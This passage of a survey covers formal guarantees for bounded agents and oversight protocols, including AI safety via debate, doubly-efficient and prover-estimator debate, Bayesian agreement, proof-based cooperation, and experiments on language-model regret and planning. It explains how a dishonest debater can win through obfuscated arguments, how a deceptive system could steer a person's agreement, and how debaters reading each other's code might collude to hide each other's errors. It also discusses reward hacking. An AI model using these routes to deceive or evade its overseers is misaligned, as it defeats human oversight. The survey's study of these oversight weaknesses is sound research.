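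*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method for a special case. It estimates the average output of wide neural networks with random weights by analysing the weights instead of running the network on many inputs. The paper leaves open whether this can match sampling for very deep or narrow networks. Extending the method to trained networks, which matter most for safety, will probably require information about how training went. A reliable method for trained networks might estimate failure rates such as 10⁻⁹ without billions of trials.

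### Any behavior for any finite time

A logical inductor could give useless probabilities on every day of a plant's 30-year life, which is about 11,000 days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. We could therefore set all of a logical inductor's prices to 0 for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days without violating the criterion. The same is true of bounded rational inductive agents, because no finite number of rounds affects whether they meet their two conditions. No finite test could therefore show that a system fails either standard. Hedge's regret bound, by contrast, gives a numerical limit on regret for every number of rounds T.

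Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that logical induction is impractical, and compare it with Solomonoff's theory instead of with algorithms in use. Its value is in showing that a computable reasoner can meet the standard at all. This was not obvious, because no computable method can meet some other standards, such as being coherent in the limit and also approaching certainty about every general statement as it sees all the instances confirmed. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that logical inductors could replace the omniscient reasoners in existing theoretical models. An alignment theorem that still held after this replacement would no longer assume an impossible agent, though it would still provide no guarantee for any particular year of operation.

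Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory can specify the best use of, say, ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem. But the proof for logical inductors can be adapted to give a finite guarantee relative to a fixed list of traders. Suppose there are only 1,000 traders, each with a budget of $1 and a weight of 1/1,000. By the same reasoning as before, none of them can win more than $2,000. If one of them buys a share in the day's theorem whenever it costs less than 90 cents, then waits for the proof before buying again, it gains at least 10 cents each time, so it can do this at most 20,000 times. If every proof arrives within ten days, the market prices the day's theorem below 90 cents on at most 200,000 days, or about 550 years.

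This bound applies only when there is a known limit on how long it takes to find each proof, so it cannot cover all theorems. The algorithm would also need a fast way to find prices, which are Brouwer fixed points, and finding such points is PPAD-complete in general, like finding Nash equilibria. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest using very fast traders in a narrow domain and approximating the prices with standard methods such as gradient descent, but leave open how well this would work. Finally, the bound limits how often the probabilities are wrong, but not how much harm the resulting decisions do.

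## Proofs about bounded agents that check, persuade or cooperate with each other

An agent that cannot solve a problem by itself may still get a reliable answer from more powerful agents, even if it does not trust them. Complexity theorists have long studied these exchanges, and AI researchers now use their methods to study how a person could oversee an AI system whose work is too complex to check directly.

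### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Each system answers a question, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. A judge who could not have found the answer on their own may still pick the right one, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

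Their main theorem replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time program and assumes that both debaters play optimally. Such a judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class that needs only polynomial memory. The proof uses the fact that we can translate any of these problems into a formula with alternating quantifiers, for example:

There is an a such that, for every b, there is a c for which
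(a or b) and (b or c) and (not b or not c)

Alice claims that the formula is true and chooses the "there is" variables. Bob claims that it is false and chooses the "for every" variables.

1. Alice sets a to true, which satisfies the first condition.
2. Bob sets b to false.
3. Alice sets c to the opposite of b, which satisfies the other two conditions.
4. The judge checks the three conditions for these values and declares Alice the winner.

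Alice would also have won if Bob had set b to true. If she had started by setting a to false, Bob could have won by setting b to false. A debate with n variables can go 2ⁿ ways, but the judge follows only one path of n moves. For n = 100, the judge checks 100 moves instead of about 10³⁰ possible debates.

Debaters can also settle what a deterministic simulation will produce after a trillion steps. Alice states the final result and the state halfway through, and Bob says which half contains an error. After 40 such rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

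The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits a judge must read if both debaters are all-powerful. Suppose the question is what a circuit of a billion logic gates outputs. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads 33 bits: 30 to identify the gate, one for its claimed output and two for its inputs. The paper applies this method to the judge's own computation and proves that, for a question of length n, reading a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem in PSPACE.

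### Obfuscated arguments

The weakest premise of these theorems is that the debaters play optimally. To choose her first move, Alice has to know which value of a makes the rest of the formula true, which is nearly as hard as the original question. Unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time debater can play optimally in every debate. A single mistake can also lose a debate that the honest side should win. If a debater makes 50 moves and gets each right with probability 0.99, the chance of a flawless debate is 61%.

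Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as analogies. Their proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they regard as an empirical question. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that tests with human debaters and judges cast doubt on this claim. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which is called the problem of obfuscated arguments.

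For example, suppose x is a 600-digit number, the product of two large primes, and Alice claims that x is prime:

1. Alice splits the numbers between 1 and x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x.
2. Bob runs a fast primality test, which shows that x is not prime, so at least one of the ten claims must be false.
3. To find out which, Bob would have to locate a factor of x, and nobody has published a polynomial-time method for this on ordinary computers.
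4. Bob picks an interval, Alice splits it into ten smaller ones, and so on until they reach a single number. If Bob picks at random, the chance that this number is a factor is less than 1 in 10⁵⁹⁸.

Alice doesn't know where the error is either, so she can lie with almost no computation. In this example the judge could run the primality test too, but most questions have no such quick test. If the judge accepts every argument in which Bob finds no error, Alice can win with false claims, but if the judge rejects every argument of this form, she loses even when x is prime.

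### Limiting the honest side's work

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument. The paper models the task as a computation of T steps, some of which require a human judgement, such as whether a study has a clear flaw. Alice writes down the result of every step, Bob points to one he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs time proportional to T log T and wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements needed does not grow with T.

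Complexity theorists can use a single untrusted system to verify any PSPACE computation that has a precise mathematical description. Human judgement has no such description, and the classic theorem behind this result can fail when a computation consults a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have two systems debate each other. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies efficient protocols for such computations that use only one system.

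People often disagree, so a second version of the theorem lets each human answer be random. At each step, Alice must state how likely a person is to say yes. If she says three quarters of raters would find a flaw in a study and Bob objects, the judge asks raters and compares their answers with her estimate. This version requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probabilities of the human answers change by at most x, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K·x. For a plan that goes ahead only if 1,000 separate checks all succeed, K can be as high as 1,000.

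The number of human judgements grows as K², so the method saves human effort only if K is well below √T. The constant is also large, since settling one objection about a human judgement in the published protocol takes about 20 million answers even for K = 1. Each debate gives the right result with probability at least 3/5, so the judge has to repeat it and take the majority result.

The theorem covers only arguments that a person could check in full, given enough time. The debaters must also predict human judgements accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if those judgements are wrong on some questions.

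### Prover-estimator debate

Writing out every step can be infeasible even for an AI system. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to debates that follow a single path, but change Bob's task. He no longer has to find the error:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
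3. Alice picks one subclaim and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. She splits that subclaim in turn, and the debate continues for d levels until a person judges one basic claim.

Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she names its direction correctly, and loses the same amount if she gets it wrong. Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1 and she gains little. An honest Alice who can prove her subclaims does better, because if Bob gives one a low probability, she can show that he made a large error.

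The guarantee for an honest Alice has two conditions. She must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and her argument must be ρ-stable. This means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For instance, if two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, a quarter of these would have to be wrong before the majority changed, and ρ is 4. If both conditions hold, Alice can expect a payoff of at least

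1/ρ^(d+1)

whatever Bob does. If she is dishonest, the argument need not be stable. For each strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to

P(Alice's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η

using a number of steps of order q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where n is the length of the question and each step may consult Alice's strategy. The proof constructs this Bob by online gradient descent, a regret-minimising method related to Hedge, which adjusts his probabilities until Alice cannot distinguish them from the truth.

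This can take more work than writing out the argument. Detecting an error rate of 1% requires η to be about 0.01/ρ^(d+1), so Bob's work includes a factor of ρ^(2(d+1)). If Alice has an argument of T steps and keeps splitting it into two halves that must both be correct, then ρ is 2, d is log₂ T, and the factor is 4T². For 1,024 steps this is about 4 million, before counting the other factors. The method saves work only if ρ is much smaller than q, so that the conclusion depends on many subclaims and can still hold when several of them are wrong.

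A mathematical proof in which every step is essential is not stable in this sense, so Alice may lose with it even though it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol then rejects a true claim instead of accepting a false one. They also point out that people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends delicately on many vague judgements. The definition of stability in the first version of their theorem made the proof fail. Three new co-authors found and corrected the error, and the revised version appeared in July 2026.

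The revised theorem implies that Alice answers nearly all questions correctly if her arguments almost always meet both conditions and training reaches an equilibrium where Bob responds almost optimally to her strategy. The theorem does not show whether training reaches such an equilibrium.

### Debate experiments

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image, and two AI agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four, so competition produced much more informative evidence. But the experiment did not test obfuscation, because the debaters could not lie about a pixel or build a long argument. Obfuscation was a serious problem in Barnes and Christiano's debates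 between people.

Most later experiments use language models as both debaters and judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found some signs that debate makes judgements more accurate on standard datasets. These studies measure whether debate helps a judge on average, while the theorems give a stronger guarantee that an honest debater with limited computing power can win against any opponent.

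### Agreement between Bayesian agents

Agreement theorems are about how long it takes to resolve a difference of opinion when everyone is assumed to be honest, unlike in debate, where one side may lie. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two Bayesian agents with the same prior cannot agree to disagree. If each knows the other's probability for an event, knows that the other knows this, and so on, the two probabilities must be equal, even if the agents have seen different evidence.

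Suppose one of nine pumps has failed, each with equal probability, and pumps 3 and 4 are old. Alice's gauge shows whether the failed pump is among pumps 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob's shows whether it is among pumps 1–4, among pumps 5–8, or pump 9. Pump 1 has failed, and they discuss how likely it is that the failed pump is old:

1. Alice knows that the failed pump is among 1–3 and says 1/3.
2. Bob knows that it is among 1–4 and says 1/2.
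3. Alice says 1/3 again. If pump 4 had failed, Bob's answer would have made her certain that the failed pump was old, so Bob can rule out pump 4. He now says 1/3 too.

Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that two agents with a common prior need to exchange only about 1/(δε²) messages of two bits each for their estimates to agree to within ε with probability 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 2,000 messages, ignoring constants, however much each agent knows. So few are enough because a Bayesian agent cannot predict which way its own estimate will move. While the agents disagree, their estimates make random steps of about ε. The estimates must stay between 0 and 1, but a random walk with steps of this size would leave that range after about 1/ε² steps.

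This bound counts messages and assumes that the agents can calculate their estimates exactly. Aaronson also considers agents that can only sample possible states of the world and evaluate the quantity they are estimating in each. They add random noise to their messages to hide small sampling errors, so an observer cannot distinguish their conversation from one between perfect Bayesians. The number of samples does not depend on how much the agents know but is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the exponent is about 8 billion. Aaronson calls the procedure impractical but expects that it "can be considerably improved".

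### Many agents and many objectives

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) models alignment as agreement among N agents, some human and some AI, about M objectives. Each objective assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states. The agents succeed if, for every objective, each pair of agents has expected values within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ. Unlike Aaronson's agents, they can start with different priors.

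Nayebi proves that for some objectives and priors, every protocol needs at least about

M·N²·log(1/ε) bits

even if the agents have unlimited computing power. The factor N² comes from a proof in an earlier version of the paper, Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, which adds a separate cost for every pair of agents. For agents with unlimited computing power, Nayebi also gives a protocol that needs a number of messages of order

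M·N²·D + M³·N⁷/(ε²δ²)

The first part comes from constructing a common prior, and the second from reaching agreement once the agents have one. If all constants are set to 1, then for 100 objectives, ten agents, a million states and ε = δ = 0.1, the lower bound is about 33,000 bits and the upper bound is about 10¹⁷ messages. Nayebi narrows the gap for protocols where the agents first construct a common prior in a certain way and no single bit changes their beliefs by more than a fixed factor. The lower bound for these protocols also grows in proportion to D.

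For agents with limited computing power, the upper bound is exponential in D. In Nayebi's example, two agents have one objective, a common prior and a tolerance of only ½. If an observer must not be able to reliably distinguish them from perfect Bayesians, the bound on the number of samples and evaluations has about 19 trillion digits. The guarantee is therefore very weak, but an upper bound for one protocol doesn't show that agreement has to take that long.

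Nayebi's lower bound for such agents concerns rare states. If two priors differ only by a probability of about e^(−D), a protocol that relies on sampling needs about e^D samples to detect the rare state. But two agents with priors this close and no other information already agree on every expected value to within e^(−D), so they don't need those samples to reach agreement.

Nayebi calls the lower bound a "No-Free-Lunch" principle and concludes that encoding all human values is inherently intractable. The theorem shows that the number of bits required can grow in proportion to the number of objectives, so an exponentially large set of unrelated objectives would take exponentially many bits, but it doesn't show that human values form such a set. With two agents and a million objectives, the lower bound for ε = 0.1 is about 13 million bits, roughly the size of one photograph. If a few principles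 determine most of people's values, the number of objectives may be much smaller. Nayebi recommends looking for such small sets, and the five ranked values in his work on provable corrigibility are one attempt.

He also concludes that "reward hacking is globally inevitable", because agents with finite samples will miss rare states where the reward is wrong. The argument supports the claim that no one can test every state in a large space. Whether a system exploits these errors depends on how it searches for reward, which the model doesn't include.

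### Agreement as a model of alignment

Agreement to within ε does not imply that either agent is right. Aaronson notes that two agents who ignore their evidence and both say ½ agree before exchanging any messages. Even perfect Bayesians can agree before sharing useful evidence. Suppose Alice and Bob each see the toss of a separate fair coin and want to know whether the coins match. Each gives a probability of ½, so they agree at once, although they could be certain if they told each other what they saw.

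*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents who exchange opinions about the best action until they agree. It proves that the value of the action they agree on can fall exponentially with the problem's communication complexity, the number of bits the agents need to exchange to solve it. Reaching agreement can also take arbitrarily many bits, even when this complexity is low.

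Agreement to within a small ε can also leave a large difference in estimated risk. If a person thinks that running a pump floods the plant with probability 0.0001 per hour and the controller's estimate is 0.0099, they agree to within 0.01. Over a year of continuous running, the person's estimate implies about one flood and the controller's implies about 87. Nayebi suggests using objectives that measure rare events directly, which helps if the designers know which events matter.

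Honesty is the most doubtful assumption. Nayebi argues that if agreement is hard for honest agents with unlimited computing power, it can only be harder for real ones. This is a sound use of a lower bound if alignment requires agreement, but an AI system might defer to a person without sharing that person's estimates, or choose the same action for different reasons. The upper bounds don't carry over to dishonest agents, since a deceptive system can send whatever messages will make a person agree with it.

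### Cooperation by proof

Programs that can read each other's source code don't have to rely on messages. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that two players can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma if both submit the same program, which cooperates when the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Neither player would gain by submitting a different program. But adding a comment to one copy would make both defect.

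Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studies a less fragile program called FairBot, which searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This is surprising because each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's, so one would expect both searches to fail. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists either guessed that the searches would fail or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

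The reason is a version of Löb's theorem. The original theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if p is provable, then p is true", it can also prove p. Let p be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate. If p has a proof of at most k characters, both programs will find it and cooperate, so p is true. This implication follows from their code and has a short proof. Critch shows that the theorem still works when proofs have limited length:

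1. We construct a sentence S that means "if S has a short proof, then the FairBots cooperate". Sentences can refer to themselves in this way by a standard technique from logic.
2. Suppose S has a short proof. The system can then also prove that S has a short proof. Combining this with S gives a proof that the FairBots cooperate, and this proof still fits within k characters.
3. The FairBots find that proof and cooperate.
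4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if S has a short proof, then the FairBots cooperate. This is exactly what S states, so we have proved S.
5. This proof of S is itself short. Its length is fixed apart from the number k, which takes only about log k characters to write. S therefore has a short proof, and by step 4 the FairBots cooperate.

Critch proves that this works for every k above some threshold but does not calculate the threshold. Step 2 also requires that proving a proof exists does not take much more space than the proof itself. Critch expects the space needed to grow only linearly with the length of the original proof in well-designed systems. If it grew exponentially, the argument could fail, because a proof of about log k characters could expand to more than k.

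FairBot considers only proofs of up to k characters, but the theorem doesn't limit its running time. With 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters, so trying every possible proof is infeasible even for a small k. A good theorem prover might find the right proof sooner, but it isn't guaranteed to.

The result extends to programs with different code. Each must provably cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and must search further if the opponent's code is longer. For a suitable choice of Critch's functions, a program that faces code of ℓ characters must extend its search to proofs that are longer by roughly 6ℓ² characters. For 10,000 characters of code, that is about 600 million extra characters. If the proof system is sound, such a program can be designed to cooperate only after proving that the opponent will, so that no opponent can exploit it.

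Cooperation can still fail. If one program's search limit is too low, that program defects, and the other then finds no proof of cooperation and defects too. Cooperation also fails if an opponent would cooperate but no short proof of this exists, which is likely for a large neural network. The theorem also assumes that the code each program reads is the code the other will run.

A small change to the rule can reverse the outcome. Suppose a program searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will defect, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Two copies of this program defect against each other when k is large, even though the program looks friendlier than FairBot because it cooperates by default. This follows from Critch's theorem, because if there is a proof of at most k characters that the two copies defect, they will find it and defect.

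FairBot is computable, unlike agents with reflective oracles. It can also cooperate in a single round, whereas bounded rational inductive agents learn to cooperate over many rounds.

### What each side has to compute

| Protocol | Work for the weaker party | What the guarantee assumes about the others |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge one path of polynomial length | Both debaters play optimally, with unlimited computing power |
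| Doubly-efficient debate | Judge one step, with a number of human answers that grows like K² | The honest debater can write out the whole argument and predict human judgement |
| Prover-estimator debate | Judge one basic claim | An honest prover can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument; the estimator can compute more than the prover |
| Agreement | Update by Bayes' rule after every message, or imitate this by sampling | Everyone is honest |
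| Cooperation by proof | Search all proofs up to a given length | The others run the code they show, and it provably follows the rule |

Debate requires the least from a person and is the only one of these approaches that accounts for lying, but it needs a capable opponent for every liar. It is also vulnerable to the judge's own errors. In doubly-efficient debate, the right answer is defined as the one that human judgements would lead to, so if most people would overlook a flaw in a study, an honest debater who points it out loses.

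Debate also depends on the two systems working against each other. If the debaters care only about winning, neither can benefit from colluding, because one's gain is the other's loss. But if both also value something outside the debate and can read each other's code, they might cooperate as FairBots do. Neither would then expose the other's errors, and the theorems about debate would no longer apply.

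## Experiments and practice

Experimental results automatically reflect the computing resources a system needs, because the system has to run on a real machine. But they cover only the problems that researchers chose to test.

### Monte Carlo AIXI

AIXI averages over all programs and searches all possible futures. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) replaced both with feasible approximations.

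Their agent uses prediction suffix trees, simple models that predict the next bit from the most recent ones. There are 458,330 such trees that look back at most five bits, and the agent looked back between 32 and 96 bits. Context-tree weighting, a method from data compression, calculates the exact Bayesian average over all trees up to the chosen depth, in time proportional to that depth. The structure of the trees makes it unnecessary to list each one, as with the routes through a network.

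The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates random futures and runs more simulations of actions that have done well so far. In a version of the game Pacman, an exact search four steps ahead would have to cover about 5 × 10²¹ combinations of actions and observations. The agent instead ran 500 simulations per move.

The agent came close to the best possible average reward on eight small problems. The table shows what four of them required on a workstation of the time.

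| Problem | Steps of experience | Simulations per move | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Noughts and crosses, against random play | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |

In the tiger problem, one door hides a tiger and another hides gold. The agent gets a reward of 10 for finding the gold, −100 for meeting the tiger, and −1 each time it listens. Listening gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door after one report has an expected value of −6.5, but after two matching reports the expected value is about 6.7. The agent has to learn all of this from experience.

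The Pacman game has about 10⁶⁰ states, and nobody knows the best policy. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill.

Veness and colleagues prove that an ideal planner with a similar mixture comes arbitrarily close to the best average reward over a long enough life. The proof assumes that the next observation depends only on a limited number of recent steps, and that the agent can always return to every situation, which excludes traps. The guarantee applies less clearly to the agent in the experiments. It explored by trying random actions because planning its exploration properly was intractable, and its simulations converge to the right values only with enough time.

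### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated random programs, ran each for up to 1,000 steps and trained neural networks to predict the output symbol by symbol. A network that reached the lowest possible average loss would make the same predictions as a Bayesian agent with a computable version of Solomonoff's prior.

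Another experiment tested how close networks can get to the exact Bayesian answer, using sequences for which context-tree weighting gives that answer. On 6,000 test sequences of 256 symbols, the same length as in training, the largest Transformer matched context-tree weighting. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the Transformers failed, and LSTMs, an older type of network, did best.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much error a small shortfall in training can cause. In their example, a trained predictor agrees with the ideal one except after a certain opening, to which the ideal predictor gives a probability of 2⁻³⁰. For the million bits after that opening, the trained predictor gives 0 and 1 equal probability. Only about one training sequence in a billion starts this way, so the average loss per sequence rises by less than 0.001 bits. But if an environment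 with a prior weight of about 2⁻³⁰ always produces the same sequence, starting with this opening, the trained predictor's total squared error there is at least 500,000, while the ideal predictor's is at most about 21.

If training falls short of the ideal loss by η, the extra error in an environment with prior weight w can be of order η/w, but the average over the prior is only of order η. Li and Teng also consider what happens when environment probabilities change after training. If no environment becomes more than C times as likely as in training, the average error is of order log C + Cη. For η = 0.001, ignoring constants, this is about 11 when C is 1,000 and about a million when C is a billion.

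*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Tom Sterkenburg's stronger negative finding that no computable approximation can have any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties. Li and Teng's theorem is consistent with this. If a computable predictor stayed within some finite η of Solomonoff's predictor on sequences of unlimited length, its total error would be finite in every computable environment. But for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence on which it is always wrong. A network can therefore meet the theorem's condition only up to some length, or for a narrower class of environments.

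### Language models as online learners

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the regret of GPT-4 and other language models. In each round, the model saw the past losses of two actions and stated a probability for each action. In most tests with random or smoothly changing losses, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds. Results in repeated games were similar.

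No finite experiment can show that average regret approaches zero, so Park and colleagues tested statistically for a downward trend. In a 500-round test with random losses, GPT-4o saw only each action's total loss, and its regret grew roughly as T^0.85, where T is the number of rounds. The regret of a tuned algorithm of the same type as Hedge grew as T^0.6. At these rates, doubling the number of rounds lowers average regret by about 10% for GPT-4o and 24% for the algorithm.

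GPT-4 did well on a classic sequence in which the better action alternates, because it detected the pattern. When Park and colleagues added noise to a similar sequence, they could no longer rule out regret growing in proportion to the number of rounds. The same happened in a test where the losses depended on the model's answers: the action to which the model gave the higher probability always lost 10, and the other lost 0. An agent that gives one action a 60% probability in every round loses 6 per round on average, while the better fixed action loses at most 5, so its regret grows by at least 1 per round. Hedge avoids this by keeping its probabilities close to 50% when the two actions' total losses are close.

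Exploration is harder, because the agent sees only the outcome of the action it picks. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) found that in most of the setups it tested, the model often stopped trying the best option after a few rounds and never returned to it. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents that had to choose which peer to rely on also tended to settle on one early. Running such an agent longer does not help, because it learns nothing new about the options it ignores.

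Small changes can improve the results. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 had lower regret over 100 rounds with four experts when it kept notes. In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* (2025), Park, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on low-regret runs. Park and Liu's team trained small models with regret as the loss, and proved that this training can produce a known low-regret algorithm in a single attention layer. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends this approach to swap regret. These proofs do not cover full-size language models.

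*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) separates errors in belief from errors in choice. It compares each model's decisions with those of an agent that has the correct probabilities. With minimal reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had an average loss of 0.042 on a normalised scale, of which 0.007 came from wrong beliefs and 0.035 from poor choices given those beliefs. With more reasoning, the total fell to 0.005 and the loss from poor choices almost disappeared, so the extra computation mainly helped the model act on what it already believed.

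### Planning as problems grow

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested language models on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 25 attempts per size and a limit of 64,000 tokens (word fragments). It was nearly perfect with five disks (31 moves) but almost always failed with eight (255 moves). Near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, models also began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although most were well below the limit.

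*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the design confuses reasoning with the ability to write out a long answer. At ten tokens per move, the solution for 13 disks would take about 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the token limit, but the solution for eight disks would take only about 2,600. It also points out that some of the puzzles were impossible. In the river-crossing puzzle, for example, a boat for three cannot get six or more pairs across under the rules. But Claude had already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves.

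The comment's third objection, that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty, is the most important here. A simple rule gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi, and a program of a few lines can carry it out, so the collapse is not evidence for the hardness theorems about planning. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving models the algorithm did not help, so the models' difficulty was in carrying out the steps. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) finds that accumulated small random errors explain the collapse. For example, a model that gets each move right with probability 0.99 completes 31 moves without error 73% of the time, but 255 moves only 8% of the time.

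Later models still have such limits, but results depend heavily on the task. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro on nine adjustable puzzles and reports that performance collapsed sharply once a solution required too many steps. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, solved about 97% of PlanBench, a set of STRIPS-style planning tasks. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone, but solved every task in three of the four sets when it used a pipeline that first writes the problem in a formal planning language.

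*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) used block-stacking tasks with up to 477 blocks. Its results don't contradict the hardness theorems, because planning how to stack blocks is NP-hard only when the plan must be the shortest possible.

Models do worse against an opponent. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 lost almost every game of Connect Four to a moderately strong Monte Carlo tree search program, typically collapsing within ten moves. Connect Four has a fixed board, and computers solved it completely decades ago, so these losses don't reflect a limit on what is computable in reasonable time. Stronger models have since replaced all three.

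### How people plan

Resource-rational analysis predicts that people will save computation when they plan, for instance by choosing subgoals. If a plan has ten steps with three options at each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible plans, but with a fixed subgoal halfway, a planner has to consider only 2 × 3⁵ = 486 five-step sequences. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* tested this idea in a large behavioral experiment and found that a model that weighs a plan's utility against the computation it requires predicted people's subgoals well. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* reports a similar pattern in how long players think about their moves.

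These experiments support the claim that people take the effort of thinking into account, but they do not show that people come within any fixed distance of the best trade-off. The prediction also depends on how much effort the researchers assume each computation takes. According to *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, many earlier studies used problems small enough to search exhaustively, and it is still unclear how people solve larger ones.

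### Satisfiability in practice

Random 3-SAT formulas show how much difficulty can vary within one NP-complete problem. Each condition holds for 7/8 of all assignments, so a formula with 100 variables and 300 random conditions has 2¹⁰⁰ × (7/8)³⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10¹², solutions on average. With 600 conditions, the average is only 0.00002. Large formulas are almost always solvable below about 4.27 conditions per variable and almost never solvable above it. Researchers call this abrupt change a phase transition, by analogy with freezing.

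The hardest random formulas are close to this threshold. Formulas with far fewer conditions have many solutions, while in those with far more, most guesses soon lead to a contradiction. Near the threshold, a solver may have to make many guesses before it finds a solution or a contradiction.

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL:

1. The solver guesses the value of a variable.
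2. It works out what follows. If a is false and one condition is "a or b", for example, b must be true.
3. If it reaches a contradiction, it traces which guesses were responsible and adds a new condition that forbids this combination.
4. It goes back to a guess that the new condition affects and continues from there.

If a contradiction depends on only two of 50 guesses, the condition a CDCL solver adds in response excludes a quarter of all assignments. This works well on formulas from chip design and software checking, where most conditions connect only a few closely related parts. CDCL solvers can often solve such formulas with millions of variables, but they can fail on random formulas near the threshold with fewer than a thousand variables.

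This success is consistent with the NP-completeness of 3-SAT, because CDCL is still slow on some formulas, and the proof of this does not depend on any unproved assumption. One such formula encodes the claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with at most one in each. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that refuting this formula by resolution, the form of reasoning behind CDCL, takes exponentially many steps. A standard CDCL solver therefore takes exponential time on these formulas, even though the claim is obviously false.

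Fortnow expects that the algorithm that refuted ETH will never beat CDCL. He also wrote on the Computational Complexity blog in November 2026 that, apart from codebreaking, he was running out of real-world problems that would still need P = NP. Codebreaking is different because cipher designers deliberately make their instances hard.

### Long tasks and forecasts

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that researchers first record how long skilled people take to complete each task, then estimate how a model's chance of success depends on that time. The model's time horizon is the time at which that chance is 50%. In March 2025, METR found that the best public models had a horizon of about an hour, and that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. Most of the original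 tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR had to add longer ones as models improved.

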